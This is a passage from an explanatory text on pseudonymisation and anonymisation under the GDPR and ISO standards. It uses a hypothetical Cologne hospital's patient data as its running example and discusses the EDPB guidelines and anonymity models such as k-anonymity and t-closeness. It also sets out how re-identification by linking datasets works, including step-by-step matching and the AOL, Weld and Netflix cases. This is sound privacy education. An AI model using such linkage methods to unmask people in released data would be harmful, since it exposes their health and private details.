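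If the hospital published this table, the table would fail both definitions, however good the codes were. The remaining attributes are enough to identify Ahlers, which violates the standard's first condition. Under the GDPR, the neighbour's knowledge is itself additional information, and the hospital cannot keep it separate. The hospital would have to remove the date of birth and postcode or make them coarser, as in the version with only the decade and the city.

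The answer may be different if only two analysts ever see the table, on a locked-down computer system. The EDPB's guidelines deal mainly with who sees the data.

### The pseudonymisation domain

The EDPB introduces the term "pseudonymisation domain" for the setting in which the controller wants to prevent anyone from attributing the data to a person. It includes the people who work there, their computers and the information available to them. The controller normally chooses the domain, which may consist of one department, one outside recipient, or everyone who might try to break in. Staff with permission to use the list of names are always outside it.

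The smaller and better isolated the domain, the less the controller has to change the data. The dates of birth may stay if the hospital's two analysts cannot copy the table, search the internet from the same system or open patient files, and the risk of linking the table to other information is insignificant. If the purpose is to protect patients against hackers, the domain includes the hackers, and the hospital has to assume that they can look up birthdays.

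One of the EDPB's examples closely resembles the Cologne case. A university hospital wants administrative staff to analyse treatment data in a system with only medium security. It gives them diagnoses, lengths of stay, procedures and encrypted patient numbers, but leaves out discharge letters. It also withholds the records of notorious cases, of patients who attract public interest and of people connected with the hospital, because the staff might recognise them even without an identifier.

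Stalla-Bourdillon (2025), in *The EDPB 01/2025 Guidelines on Pseudonymisation*, criticises the EDPB for defining a direct identifier as something that distinguishes a person from everyone else in a context. A pseudonym does that, so on this definition pseudonymised data would always identify people directly. She proposes separating whether a value is unique to a person from whether an attacker could have access to it in connection with that person. A code is unique, but inside a well-sealed domain nobody can connect it to anyone. She also objects that, in the guidelines, the EDPB confuses whether data relates to a person with whether that person is identifiable, and cites none of the CJEU's cases on identifiability.

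These faults are fairly easy to repair. A harder problem is that the controller decides which attackers the data must withstand. Stalla-Bourdillon notes that the remaining risk is likely to be higher when the controller ignores outside attackers. Two hospitals could both describe their data as pseudonymised although only one had considered theft. The EDPB requires the controller to establish that the risk of attribution within the domain is insignificant, but it sets no figure. Privacy Laws & Business' *EDPB advises on pseudonymisation for GDPR compliance* (2025) likewise finds that the guidelines leave open how organisations should assess effectiveness in practice. Stalla-Bourdillon still considers the guidelines a step in the right direction.

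The EDPB accepted comments on its January 2025 draft guidelines until 14 March 2025, and it was still working on the guidelines in February 2026. The final guidelines it announced after its September 2026 plenary meeting concerned the Digital Services Act, so the January 2025 draft appears to be the current text in December 2026. The draft is out of date on one point, its description of pseudonymised data as personal even when someone else holds the additional information. The CJEU rejected that general rule eight months after the draft, in EDPS v SRB.

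### What pseudonymisation earns in law

Pseudonymisation is not one of the six legal bases, so it cannot make unlawful processing lawful. If the hospital has a legal basis and an Article 9 exception for training its model, the EDPB considers that the basis also covers the work of replacing the names. If it has none, the codes do not supply one. What they can do is help the hospital to meet other requirements:

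- Article 6(4) lists factors for deciding whether a new purpose is compatible with the original one, and safeguards such as pseudonymisation are among them. The hospital collected its records for treatment, so this matters for training.
- Article 25 requires controllers to build data protection into their systems from the start, and gives pseudonymisation as an example.
- Article 32 requires security appropriate to the risk, and names pseudonymisation next to encryption.
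- Article 89 requires safeguards for research, statistics and archiving. These may include pseudonymisation if the purpose can be achieved that way.

Pseudonymisation can also tip the balancing test in favour of a controller that relies on legitimate interests, because it reduces the harm to the people concerned. It is not sufficient by itself in any of these cases. The GDPR does not impose a general duty to pseudonymise, although other laws sometimes do. Italian law, for example, requires it for genetic data. A proposed new GDPR article on pseudonymisation, part of the Digital Omnibus reform, is not yet law.

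As controller, the hospital must still inform patients, limit how long it keeps the data and answer their requests. If thieves steal the coded table without the list, the hospital may be able to avoid notifying the patients individually, but only after checking what the thieves could learn from the table's contents. If someone reverses the codes without permission, that is itself a personal data breach.

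Codes can make people's rights harder to use. Under Article 11, controllers that cannot identify the data subject are exempt from the rights of access and correction, unless the person supplies information that makes identification possible. The EDPB therefore wants controllers to explain how people can obtain and present their own code. Stalla-Bourdillon points out that Article 11 does not suspend the right to object, and asks the EDPB for examples of how someone could exercise it.

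### Names in letters and notes

The hospital may also want to train its model on discharge letters, since they include details missing from the table, such as whether a patient lives alone. Names can appear anywhere in a letter rather than in a single column, and they include those of relatives, family doctors and employers as well as the patient's.

Pseudonymisation software first detects identifiers and then replaces them. It finds telephone and insurance numbers by their pattern. It may find names using lists or a trained model that classifies each word by its context. Names are harder to detect in German because all nouns are capitalised, so "Koch" can be a surname or the word for "cook". A tool can also mistake "Parkinson" for a patient's name and remove the diagnosis.

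An identity can be replaced with the same code every time or with a new random code at each mention. ENISA gives the example of a record of five messages between two computers. With consistent codes, an analyst can still see that there were two computers and count how many messages each one sent. With a new code for every mention, there seem to be ten computers. Similarly, if "Ahlers" becomes a different code in each sentence of a letter, a model can no longer learn that the man who lives alone is the man who missed his medication. The hospital could use one code per person within a letter and new codes in the next, which would keep each letter coherent but prevent the model from following a patient's history across letters.

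Using the same code for a person across documents makes every missed name more harmful. Suppose a letter refers to the patient as H3V8 throughout, except for one sentence in which the software overlooked "Ahlers". A reader then knows that H3V8 is Ahlers and can identify him in every other letter that uses the code.

Even a low miss rate can leave many names in a large set of documents. For example, a tool that found 99% of names would miss about 2,000 in 10,000 letters with 20 names each. If the misses were random, each letter would have a 0.99²⁰, or 82%, chance of having every name removed, so about 1,800 letters would still contain a name. In practice the misses are unlikely to be random, because software tends to have more trouble with misspelt and unusual names, and unusual names are also the easiest to trace.

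A tool's accuracy on news articles or English records is a poor guide to its accuracy on German discharge letters, so the hospital has to check a sample of its own letters by hand. Even if 300 randomly chosen letters contain no missed name, about 1% of all letters could still contain one (the upper limit at 95% confidence), or about 100 letters out of 10,000.

The hospital can reduce the damage from a missed name by replacing the other names with invented ones instead of codes. A missed "Ahlers" then appears among made-up names, and a reader cannot easily tell which one is real. The rest of the text can still identify the patient. A letter about a goalkeeper who broke his leg in last year's cup final identifies him without a name, and language models can sometimes recognise people from much less specific details.

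## Anonymisation, its definitions, techniques and tests

Anyone who holds the list matching codes to patients can still identify the patient in a pseudonymised record. Anonymisation removes that possibility. ISO/IEC 29100 and the GDPR differ on who must be unable to identify the patient afterwards, so the same file can be anonymous under one and personal data under the other.

### Two definitions

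Clause 3.2 of ISO/IEC 29100, in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, defines anonymisation as irreversibly altering personal data so that nobody, including the controller acting alone or "in collaboration with any other party", can still identify the data subject directly or indirectly. Clause 5.4.5 also requires anonymisation to meet both conditions for pseudonymisation and destroy linkability. To do this, the organisation either erases the identities, or replaces them with aliases and destroys the table that connects the two.

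No article of the GDPR defines anonymisation. Recital 26 excludes data from the regulation if the data subject is not, or is no longer, identifiable by means reasonably likely to be used. The EDPB's draft guidelines of July 2026 count any processing that achieves this as anonymisation, whether or not the controller deletes the original data.

On the relative view of identifiability, the coarser version of the Cologne records may therefore be anonymous for the research institute. Under the standard, it is still personal data even if the hospital has destroyed the codes, because the hospital could compare each row with its own files. The standard counts only the means that someone can reasonably use, but these clearly include checking one's own files.

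To anonymise individual records under clause 3.2, the hospital would therefore usually have to delete the originals, but German law requires it to keep patient records for ten years after treatment ends. In the meantime, it could release aggregate figures, such as the share of all its patients who have diabetes, which not even the hospital can trace to one person.

### The AOL search logs

Even without the code table, the rest of a record can identify someone. In August 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches made by some 650,000 users over three months. It intended the data for researchers and had replaced each user name with a number. Within days two *New York Times* reporters, Michael Barbaro and Tom Zeller, had identified user 4417749 as Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow. She had searched for landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, for several people with the surname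 Arnold, and for homes sold in a particular housing development. Arnold confirmed that the searches were hers. She told the reporters that she routinely researched medical conditions for her friends, so queries such as "hand tremors" and "bipolar" could give a false impression of her own health. AOL had already withdrawn the file, but copies were circulating online.

The reporters never used AOL's table of names, so destroying it would not have protected her. The number made her much easier to identify. Thousands of people might search for landscapers in Lilburn, but the number linked that search to all her others. The file therefore failed the standard's definition in two ways, because its records were still linkable and the remaining attributes identified her. If AOL had assigned a new number to every search, it would have removed most of the links, but the file would still have contained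 searches in which people typed their own names and addresses.

### Suppression, generalisation, noise and aggregation

After deleting the names, the hospital has to change the remaining attributes. It can do this in several ways, each of which leaves the readmission model with less information.

Suppression means deleting a column, a row or a single cell. The hospital might blank out Stefan Ahlers's diagnosis because of the stigma attached to HIV. But if it blanks out only stigmatised illnesses, a blank suggests that the patient has one. The EDPB's draft covers inferences from missing values and inferences that rely on knowledge of the anonymisation process.

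Generalisation replaces a precise value with a broader one. Ahlers's date of birth becomes "1970s", which covers 3,652 possible dates, and his postcode becomes 508xx. The model can no longer distinguish a patient born in 1961 from one born in 1969, although an eight-year age difference can considerably affect the risk of readmission.

Adding noise means changing values at random. If the hospital moves each admission date by its own random number of days, it destroys the thirty-day interval that the model is meant to predict. If it moves all of one patient's dates by the same random number, the interval survives, but a colleague who knows that Ahlers arrived on 3 February and returned on 12 May can look for two admissions 98 days apart. The EDPB warns that it is typically hard to determine whether inaccuracies are large enough to prevent linkage. Differential privacy, a mathematical limit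 on how much one person's data can change a result, can be used to choose the amount of noise.

Aggregation replaces individual records with totals or averages. It is often the safest of these techniques, but someone may be able to subtract one total from another to work out one person's figure. In an EDPB example, a company publishes the combined salary of its engineers, €550,000 a year. An internal report shows that five of the six engineers form a team whose salaries total €480,000. Anyone with both documents can work out that the sixth engineer earns €70,000.

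Controllers often combine techniques. Daldrop (2026) presented an example from a project group of the German data protection authorities, in which cars report their movements so that other drivers can change route. The reports give the road section instead of the exact position and a speed range instead of the exact speed. They omit the manufacturer and appear only when a minimum number of vehicles is on that section. The presentation was a working draft, not the authorities' final position.

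ISO/IEC 20889, a companion standard from 2018, classifies these techniques and others, such as sampling and synthetic data. It also describes formal models for measuring how much protection they give, the best known of which is k-anonymity.

### k-anonymity and its repairs

Pierangela Samarati and Latanya Sweeney introduced k-anonymity in 1998. A dataset is k-anonymous if every record shares its combination of quasi-identifiers with at least k − 1 others. Someone who matches the dataset to an outside source cannot narrow the search to fewer than k candidates, as Rijo (2026) notes in *Explaining k-anonymity*.

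With exact dates of birth and full postcodes, the hospital's table has k = 1. With the decade of birth and the first three digits of the postcode, it has k = 3:

| Born | Sex | Postcode | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | F | 506xx | Diabetes |
| 1960s | F | 506xx | Diabetes |
| 1960s | F | 506xx | Diabetes |
| 1970s | M | 508xx | Asthma |
| 1970s | M | 508xx | HIV |
| 1970s | M | 508xx | Depression |

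A neighbour who knows that Ahlers is in the table now cannot tell which of three rows is the right one. But a neighbour of Renate Vogt can still learn that she has diabetes, because all three women in her group have it. A larger k would not prevent this if the additional women had diabetes too.

Ashwin Machanavajjhala and colleagues proposed l-diversity in 2006 to deal with this. In its simplest form, it requires every group to contain at least l different values of the sensitive attribute. The men's group has l = 3 and the women's has l = 1, so the table as a whole is only 1-diverse, which gives no protection.

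Counting the different values in a group ignores how common each value is. Suppose 1% of a hospital's patients have HIV, and half the patients in one group do. The group is 2-diverse, but anyone who knows that a patient is in it can raise their estimate of the probability that the patient has HIV from 1% to 50%.

Ninghui Li and colleagues proposed t-closeness in 2007 to limit such shifts. It requires the distribution of the sensitive attribute in each group to lie within a distance t of its distribution in the whole table. For categories with no natural order, such as diagnoses, the distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of proportions.

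In the whole table, half the patients have diabetes and one sixth have each of the other conditions. In the women's group, everyone has diabetes. The calculation for the women is:

½ × (|1 − ½| + |0 − ⅙| + |0 − ⅙| + |0 − ⅙|) = ½

For the men, who have one third each of asthma, HIV and depression, it is:

½ × (|0 − ½| + |⅓ − ⅙| + |⅓ − ⅙| + |⅓ − ⅙|) = ½

Both groups are therefore equally far from the distribution in the whole dataset, although the men's group looked much better when judged by the number of diagnoses. The neighbour can rule out diabetes for Ahlers, and the probability that Ahlers has HIV has risen from one sixth to one third.

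If t is zero, every group has the same mix of diagnoses as the whole table, so a person's group reveals nothing about their diagnosis. But a model can then no longer learn from the table how illness varies with age or sex, which may be what the hospital wanted the data for. Choosing t therefore means weighing the loss of privacy against the loss of useful information, and the mathematics does not determine that choice.

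All three models also require the hospital to decide in advance which columns an intruder might know. The full records contain treatments, laboratory values and dates, and a health insurer knows many of them. If the hospital treats these as quasi-identifiers too, it soon has too few patients with matching values to form groups. Twenty yes-or-no columns allow more than a million combinations, about a hundred for each patient in a file of 10,000.

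### From Opinion 05/2014 to the EDPB's draft

Regulators have not made any of these models the legal test. In Opinion 05/2014, the Article 29 Working Party, the EDPB's predecessor, asked whether anyone can still single out a person in an anonymised dataset, link records about the same person within the dataset or across two, or infer the value of an attribute with significant probability. The Working Party also held that a dataset stays personal if the controller removes the identities but keeps the original individual records. On that point it was closer to ISO/IEC 29100 than to the CJEU's later judgments.

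The EDPB's draft keeps the three questions but changes their content, turning them into criteria called No Record Isolation, No Linkage and No Inference. The first replaces what McCann FitzGerald's *New EDPB Guidelines on Anonymisation* calls "No Singling Out". Isolating a record means finding a unique row in a file, while singling out means distinguishing the person behind it in the world. According to *An expert consensus on identification likelihood in NeuroImaging data* (2026), Québec's 2024 regulation does not separate the two, and its test is whether someone can isolate or distinguish a person within a dataset.

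A dataset meets **No Record Isolation** if it contains no unique combination of values that relates to one individual. The combination includes every value in the record, including sensitive ones. PPC Land's *EDPB replaces 2014 anonymity test with 3-part framework for ad data* (2026) describes the Board's example of five patients, each with a sex, date of birth, postcode and autoimmune disease. All five combinations are unique, so the dataset fails the test.

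**No Linkage** requires that nobody can match a record, with certainty or high likelihood, to a record about the same person in another dataset. In an example that PPC Land also describes, a board game shop removes names and contact details from its sales records, but customers list the games they own on a public website, so someone can match their collections to their purchases. The EDPB considers the criterion likely to be met when the information exists nowhere else and does not correlate with information that exists elsewhere. Hospital data rarely meets it because insurers and family doctors also hold much of the same data.

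**No Inference** is narrower than its 2014 counterpart. Only a specific and meaningful inference violates it. An inference is specific if it concerns a single identified or identifiable person. It is meaningful if its use is liable to affect that person's rights and interests, it relies on the dataset, and nobody could have drawn it from general knowledge or from data about the population at large. Suppose the hospital's records show that patients with diabetes and kidney disease often return within thirty days, and a nurse concludes that a new patient with both is at risk. That conclusion is personal data about the new patient, but it does not make the old records personal data, because otherwise almost no useful medical dataset could be anonymous.

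To establish whether an inference relies on an individual's data, the EDPB would first trace how the inference is made. If the process is too opaque to trace, the controller can anonymise the original data twice, once with that individual's records and once without them, and check whether the inference can still be made.

The EDPB's comparison can mislead in a small table, where tracing the neighbour's reasoning gives a better answer. The neighbour's conclusion that Renate Vogt has diabetes depends on her data, because it starts from the fact that she is in the table, which would be false without her row. The comparison can miss this. If the hospital removes her row, the two remaining women still have diabetes, so the conclusion would seem not to depend on her data. The comparison also assumes that the remaining data represents the population at large, but two patients are too few to represent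 women in Cologne.

### The hospital's table under the three criteria

A controller can apply the criteria in two ways. Under the simplified approach, it ignores differences between the people who might see the data and asks whether anyone could identify someone from it. Under the contextual approach, it examines what each relevant person or organisation could realistically do. The contextual approach follows the legal standard more exactly, but a controller that overlooks somebody's knowledge may wrongly call its data anonymous. Under the simplified approach, a controller may instead treat anonymous data as personal. Stephenson Harwood's *The EDPB's guidelines on anonymisation* (2026) points out that a complainant therefore cannot use this approach to prove that a controller holds personal data. The EDPB suggests starting with the simplified approach and turning to the contextual one if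 a problem appears.

Under the simplified approach, the generalised table fails all three criteria:

| Criterion | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| No Record Isolation | Met, because the three rows are identical | Failed, because each man has a different diagnosis |
| No Linkage | Failed if another dataset shows who was a patient, since all three rows carry the same diagnosis | Failed if an insurer has only one matching customer with HIV |
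| No Inference | Failed, because membership of the group reveals diabetes | Failed once the insurer has made the match and learns anything new from the row |

The first row of results shows why k-anonymity does not guarantee No Record Isolation. The hospital calculated k from the decade of birth, sex and postcode, but the EDPB also counts the diagnosis. The variety of diagnoses in Ahlers's group hides his illness from his neighbour but also makes his row unique. A group with two diagnoses needs at least four patients, two with each, to avoid unique rows. Once the hospital adds laboratory values, it can hardly avoid them.

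A unique record does not necessarily allow anyone to single out a person, so the assessment continues. PPC Land reports the EDPB's example of a cinema survey with thirty free-text questions. Almost every set of answers is unique, but nothing connects a set to an identifiable person, so the data can still be anonymous. If a record fails No Linkage, the controller adds the linked information to it and tests the expanded record against the criteria again. If the expanded record leads to a person, the data is personal, unless the contextual approach shows that no relevant organisation is reasonably likely to be able to make the link.

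The EDPB applies the contextual approach to a research institute that holds a table of diagnoses with the sex, year of birth and shortened postcode of each patient. Someone who knows these details about a patient, and knows that the patient is in the table, could link the patient to their record. The institute has strong security and prevents its staff from copying the data, but still assumes that the table might leak through an error or a hack. It considers it extremely unlikely that the leaked table would reach anyone who knows which patients took part, and therefore concludes that the table does not violate No Linkage while the institute holds it.

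That conclusion depends on participation being hard to discover. All of Vogt's visitors would know she was in the data if the Cologne hospital sent the institute the records of every patient from a given year, but they could not be sure if it sent a random tenth. The institute's reasoning is also weaker if the data leaks onto a public website, where family and friends can read it as easily as strangers. The EDPB asks for safety margins because other people's capabilities change, and it expects AI agents to further reduce the time and cost of re-identification.

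### Search records again

The criteria have already been tested on a large scale under the EU's Digital Markets Act, which requires Google's parent company, Alphabet, to share search data with competing search engines after anonymising users' personal data. The European Commission set the conditions in July 2026. Competitors receive only searches whose words at least 50 people have used, and only where at least 1,000 signed-in users share the same region, device type and language, according to Rijo (2026), in *Searches with words used by under 50 people won't reach Google rivals*.

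Such thresholds resemble k-anonymity but apply to parts of a record. *Anonymous in Name Only* (2026) found that about 44% of the search records remained unique under the Commission's measures, and concluded that the measures met none of the EDPB's three criteria. Its researchers used clues such as minority languages and Irish postcodes to link dozens of records, and built detailed profiles and histories of people's movements. They did not start with particular targets, and their attacks were easy to automate.

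The 44% figure does not prove that the data is personal. *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset* (2026), which examines data prepared under the same law, stresses that a record can be unique without enabling anyone to identify the person. The re-identifications are the stronger evidence because they link a row to a person, which uniqueness alone does not do.

In a letter of 5 May 2026, the EDPB's chair, Talus (2026), told the Commission that the proposed measures might not be sufficient for anonymisation in other circumstances. According to the attached comments, the GDPR also still applies to other people who appear in the data, such as someone whose name a user has typed. Rijo (2026), in *EDPB's Google search data letter clashes with its own guidance, lawyer says*, reports that the Board called the click data "highly unique" and suggested adding noise. The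 Brussels lawyer Peter Craddock objected that the letter was more lenient than the draft guidelines the Board issued for everyone else two months later.

### Criticism of the draft

The consultation on the draft ran from 8 July to 30 October 2026. *An expert consensus on identification likelihood in NeuroImaging data*, from November, still cites version 1.0, and no final version appears to have replaced it by December. Controllers that assessed their data under the 2014 Opinion do not have to repeat the assessment.

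Much of the criticism concerns how to apply the draft. The newsletter digidata, in *Anonymisation After SRB*, welcomes the contextual approach but calls the draft "a good legal map but a poor engineering standard". The draft gives controllers no advice on when to choose k-anonymity, noise or synthetic data. They may have to consider neighbours, rogue employees, foreign intelligence agencies and criminals, with little guidance on when each is relevant. The draft also leaves unclear how often controllers must reassess their data and who is responsible after they have passed it on. digidata proposes a rebuttable presumption that data is anonymous for defined recipients and purposes if the controller has documented tests, access controls and independent audits. That would make the law easier to apply, but the protection would depend on the quality of the audits. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes*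 (2026) calls for technical validation of the re-identification tests.

Chatzitheodorou (2026), in *It's all 'relative'*, observes that a controller can exclude a patient's relatives from the recipients of a dataset, but their genetic information may still help someone else identify the patient. The research institute's argument that friends and family would never see its table would not address this risk.

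ISO/IEC 27559, a 2022 framework for removing identities from data, fills part of the practical gap. Under it, an organisation first assesses the setting in which others will use the data, including who will have access and what they might know. It then examines the data, estimates how identifiable people are, reduces the risk and keeps the arrangement under review after release. The framework resembles the contextual approach and gives the hospital a procedure, but following it creates no legal presumption that the resulting data is anonymous under the GDPR.

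### The legal basis for anonymising

Anonymising the records needs a legal basis and, for diagnoses, an Article 9 exception. The EDPB presumes that the basis and exception for the earlier processing also cover anonymisation if it is part of the same activity and serves the same purposes. If the Cologne hospital anonymises its treatment records to build a prediction model, it cannot simply rely on that presumption and must justify the new purpose.

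The hospital must also tell patients that it will use their data to produce anonymous data, and keep a record of its method and tests. If it relies on legitimate interests for the earlier processing, promptly anonymising the data and deleting the originals can count in its favour. It should not call the file "anonymous" or "de-identified" while patients are still identifiable, so it should not use either label for the generalised table if it publishes it.

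## Re-identification by combining datasets

Deleting names does not anonymise a dataset if someone else holds the same details with the names attached. Suppose the Cologne hospital published its coded table, and a sports club put its members' names, dates of birth, sexes and postcodes online. Anyone could join the two:

1. Find the columns that both datasets share, here date of birth, sex and postcode.
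2. Take one club member, such as Stefan Ahlers, and look for hospital records with the same three values.
3. If exactly one record matches, copy its diagnosis next to his name.

A computer can do this for every member in seconds. The match may still be wrong, because the record could belong to another man in postcode 50825 who has the same birthday but is not in the club. The attacker can be certain only if nobody else in the population shares the three values.

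### How many people are unique

Eighty years contain about 29,200 birth dates. With two sexes and roughly 8,200 German postcodes, that makes some 479 million combinations for 84 million people. If every combination were equally likely, the chance that nobody else in Germany shared yours would be:

(1 − 1/479,000,000)^84,000,000 ≈ e^(−84/479) ≈ 0.84

About 84% of the population, or 70 million people, would be alone in their combination.

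People cluster by postcode and age, which lowers the share who are unique. If two postcodes have 10,000 residents each, and each postcode has 58,400 combinations of birth date and sex, about 84% of residents are unique. If 19,000 of the 20,000 people live in one postcode, the share falls to 74%, because most people now live in the crowded one. *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* (Golle, 2006) found that a 19-year-old woman in the university town of College Station, Texas, shared her age, sex and ZIP code (the American postcode) with 3,744 others, or about ten women for each birthday.

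Golle used the 2000 US census, which lists how many people of each sex and age live in each ZIP code area. The census does not publish birthdays, so he assumed that births fall evenly across the year. If n people share a sex, ZIP code and year of birth, each then has a (364/365)^(n−1) chance of having a birthday that no one else in the group shares. For a group of 200, the median for Americans under 50, the chance is 58%.

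The table compares his results with the even-spread formula, applied to both countries. Every row also includes sex and the full postcode.

| Date of birth | Germany, even spread | US, even spread | US, Golle's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day, month and year | 84% | 86.5% | 63.3% |
| Month and year | 0.5% | 1.2% | 4.2% |
| Year only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

Germany's real figure for full dates is therefore probably well below 84%. Generalising the date to the year alone lowers the American figure from 63.3% to 0.2%. At that level, however, clustering raises the number of unique people instead of lowering it. If people were spread evenly, about 50 Americans would share each combination and nobody would be unique. In reality, 0.2% of Americans, or more than half a million people, are unique because some ZIP codes have few residents and few people reach a great age.

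The best-known estimate is from Sweeney (2000), who used the 1990 census in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* and found that sex, ZIP code and full date of birth probably made 87% of Americans unique. Golle got 61% for the same year. He could not explain the gap, but suspected that the 1990 census gave ages by ZIP code too coarsely.

Sweeney's counting rule probably explains part of it. She divided each ZIP code's residents into age groups and counted everyone in a group as likely to be unique if the group had no more people than there were possible combinations of birth date and sex. For ages 19 to 24 there are 365 × 2 × 6 = 4,380 combinations. The rule would therefore count everyone in a group of 4,380 as likely to be unique, but only about 37% would be if their birthdays fell at random. In larger groups it counts no one, so it misses the people who are unique.

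### The governor of Massachusetts

In the 1990s, Sweeney had used such a match to find the medical record of William Weld, the governor of Massachusetts. The Group Insurance Commission, which bought health insurance for state employees, had released claims data on about 135,000 patients. It had removed names and addresses but left the date of birth, sex and ZIP code. Sweeney paid twenty dollars for the voter list of the city of Cambridge, which had 54,805 names. Six voters on the list had Weld's date of birth. Three of them were men, and only Weld lived in his ZIP code.

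In 2012 the epidemiologist Daniel Barth-Jones objected that the voter list omitted a large part of Cambridge's population. An unregistered man could have had the same birthday and ZIP code, so the list could not prove that the record was Weld's. Barth-Jones argued that Weld was identifiable mainly because he was a public figure whose hospital stay had been in the news.

Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019), in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, later calculated a 58% probability that the three attributes made Weld unique and a 77% probability that the match was correct. The second probability is higher because an attacker can pick the right record by luck even if someone else shares the same details. With one other such man, the attacker has an even chance. If the data had also included Weld's number of children, five, the probability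 of a correct match would have been 99.8%.

Barth-Jones was therefore right that the voter list did not prove the match. But attackers can also use newspapers, and a report of when someone went into hospital can provide the outside information needed to complete a match.

Sweeney's team later tested re-identification without relying on a famous patient, using profiles from the Personal Genome Project, which publishes volunteers' genetic and health information. According to *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (2013), 579 of the 1,130 profiles the team reviewed gave a date of birth, sex and ZIP code. The team matched names to 241 of those 579 profiles (42%) using voter rolls and other public records. The project confirmed 97% of the names, allowing for nicknames.

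German electoral rolls are not for sale, so an attacker in Cologne would need another source of names. An insurer has one already.

### Unique in a sample but not in the population

Many datasets cover only some of the population, which makes matches less certain. Suppose a German agency released a random 1% sample, about 840,000 people, with month and year of birth, sex and postcode. If people were spread evenly across these combinations, 95% of those in the sample would be unique in the file. But each would share their combination with about five other people in Germany on average, so only 0.5% would be unique in the whole population. An attacker who found exactly one record matching a neighbour would be right about 16% of the time, because the record could just as well belong to any of the others with the same combination.

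Some statisticians and companies conclude that publishing only a sample of records gives everyone plausible deniability. Rocher and colleagues give the example of an insurer that publishes the records of 1,000 of its 100,000 Californian customers. An employer finds a record that matches an employee's birth date, sex, ZIP code and breast cancer diagnosis. The insurer replies that the record could belong to any of the 99,000 customers it left out.

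To test this defence, the researchers built a model that uses only the sample to estimate how rare a combination of attributes is in the population. It estimates how common each value is and how strongly each pair of attributes is associated, then uses these to calculate the probability p that a random person has the whole combination. In a population of n people, the record is then unique with probability (1 − p)^(n−1). The researchers trained the model on 1% samples of census and survey data and checked its predictions against the full datasets. Of the records it rated more than 95% likely to be unique, about 5% were not unique in the US census data, and 7% on average across all their data.

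An attacker can therefore often tell which matches to trust. The insurer's defence works only for common combinations. Even then, it fails if the employer already knows that the employee is in the sample, because a unique match in the file is then enough to identify them.

The same model produced the paper's most quoted result, that 15 demographic attributes would make 99.98% of people in Massachusetts unique. This is an estimate of uniqueness, not a count of people re-identified. To use that uniqueness to identify someone, an attacker would need accurate information on all 15 attributes for that person.

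### Why more columns make protection harder

Each new fact about a patient halves the number of candidates if it fits half of the other patients by chance. Twenty such facts usually pick out one patient in a file of 10,000, and 33 are enough for all 84 million people in Germany. The population is 8,400 times larger, but the attacker needs only 13 more facts. (Real facts overlap. Someone who knows that a patient has diabetes learns little more from hearing that he takes insulin.)

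Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Sparse Datasets*, proved a general version of this result and tested it on film ratings. In October 2006, the DVD rental company Netflix had offered $1 million for a better way to predict what its customers would like. It gave contestants about 100 million dated ratings by 480,189 subscribers, without names. Netflix said that even subscribers who knew all their own ratings probably could not reliably identify their own records, because it had released only a sample and altered some of the data.

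Their algorithm compares what the attacker knows with every record. A record scores points for each film on which the rating and date roughly agree, and more points if few people rated that film. The algorithm accepts the best record only if it beats the runner-up by more than 1.5 standard deviations, and otherwise reports no match. The results depended on what the attacker knew:

- Eight ratings, two of them possibly wrong, with dates up to 14 days out, identified 99% of records.
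- Two ratings with dates up to three days out identified 68%.
- Six correct ratings out of eight, without any dates, identified 84% if the films were outside the 500 most popular.

To check that sampling did not produce false matches, the researchers deleted the target's record and ran the algorithm again. It usually returned no match, which was correct. They also located two acquaintances in the data and found that Netflix could have altered at most 1 of 306 ratings for one and 5 of 229 for the other.

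These percentages assume that the attacker already has the ratings. The researchers tested a realistic source, the Internet Movie Database, where people review films publicly, often under their own names. They tried only a few dozen users because the site's terms restricted automated collection. They found two strong matches, whose scores were 28 and 15 standard deviations above those of the next-best candidates. Nobody confirmed the identities. If the matches were right, one user's private ratings gave clues to his politics and religion that his public reviews did not.

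Netflix could hardly have prevented this by hiding columns. The data was sparse, meaning that each subscriber had rated only a tiny fraction of the films, and most had no other subscriber whose list of films was even half similar on the researchers' measure. To put subscribers into groups with identical records, as k-anonymity requires, Netflix would have had to delete most of the ratings. Keeping only the popular films would also have removed most of the data, which comes from the many obscure ones. Contestants needed to find people with similar tastes, so adding enough noise to hide those similarities would have ruined the contest.

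Location data has the same problem. In 2013 Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues studied fifteen months of phone records for 1.5 million people. Four points, each giving the hour and the nearest phone mast, singled out 95% of them. Making the data coarser helped little, because uniqueness fell only with about the tenth root of the resolution. Data ten times coarser would reduce it by about a fifth. The researchers measured uniqueness and did not attach names to the traces.

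The Cologne hospital's full records are more like these datasets than like a table of birthdays, because each patient has only a few of the thousands of possible treatments and laboratory results.

One alternative is to publish artificial records instead of real ones. *Neighborhood Watch* (2026) tested methods that start from a real record and build an artificial one by mixing the values of similar people. It measured how often an attack could link the artificial records back to the originals. With a method called Avatar, mixing values from more people made linking harder, but even with 100 people the attack succeeded for 1.07% of records in a breast cancer dataset and 3.53% in an AIDS dataset. An older method, SMOTE, remained highly vulnerable however many people it drew on.

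### Identification in larger populations

It is easier to recognise someone among a hundred people than among a million, so a small experiment can exaggerate the danger of an identification technique. In *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*, Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025) worked out how fast success declines as the group grows. They measure the average chance of a correct identification, so four people who share the same details each count as 25%. In one example, a technique that identifies 99% of people in a group of 100 and 80% in a group of 1,000 would identify about 21% in a group of 10,000.

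The formula has two parameters. The first is entropy, the average amount of information in the details the attacker knows. According to a popular rule, 33 bits are enough to identify anyone on Earth, because 2^33 is 8.6 billion, more than the world's population. This is right only if every combination of details is equally common, so the second parameter describes the tail, meaning how people with rare combinations are distributed. With 40 bits, the formula predicts 99% success across the world's population for one kind of tail and 45% for a heavier one.

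The researchers fitted the formula to results from small groups and used it to predict results for groups ten times larger. The predictions were typically off by 4 to 5 percentage points when the attacker's details matched the records exactly, and by about 10 points for machine-learning techniques that work from approximate information. Some techniques lose accuracy much more slowly than the example above as the number of people grows, including an attack on location and grocery-shopping data in *Expanding the attack surface*.

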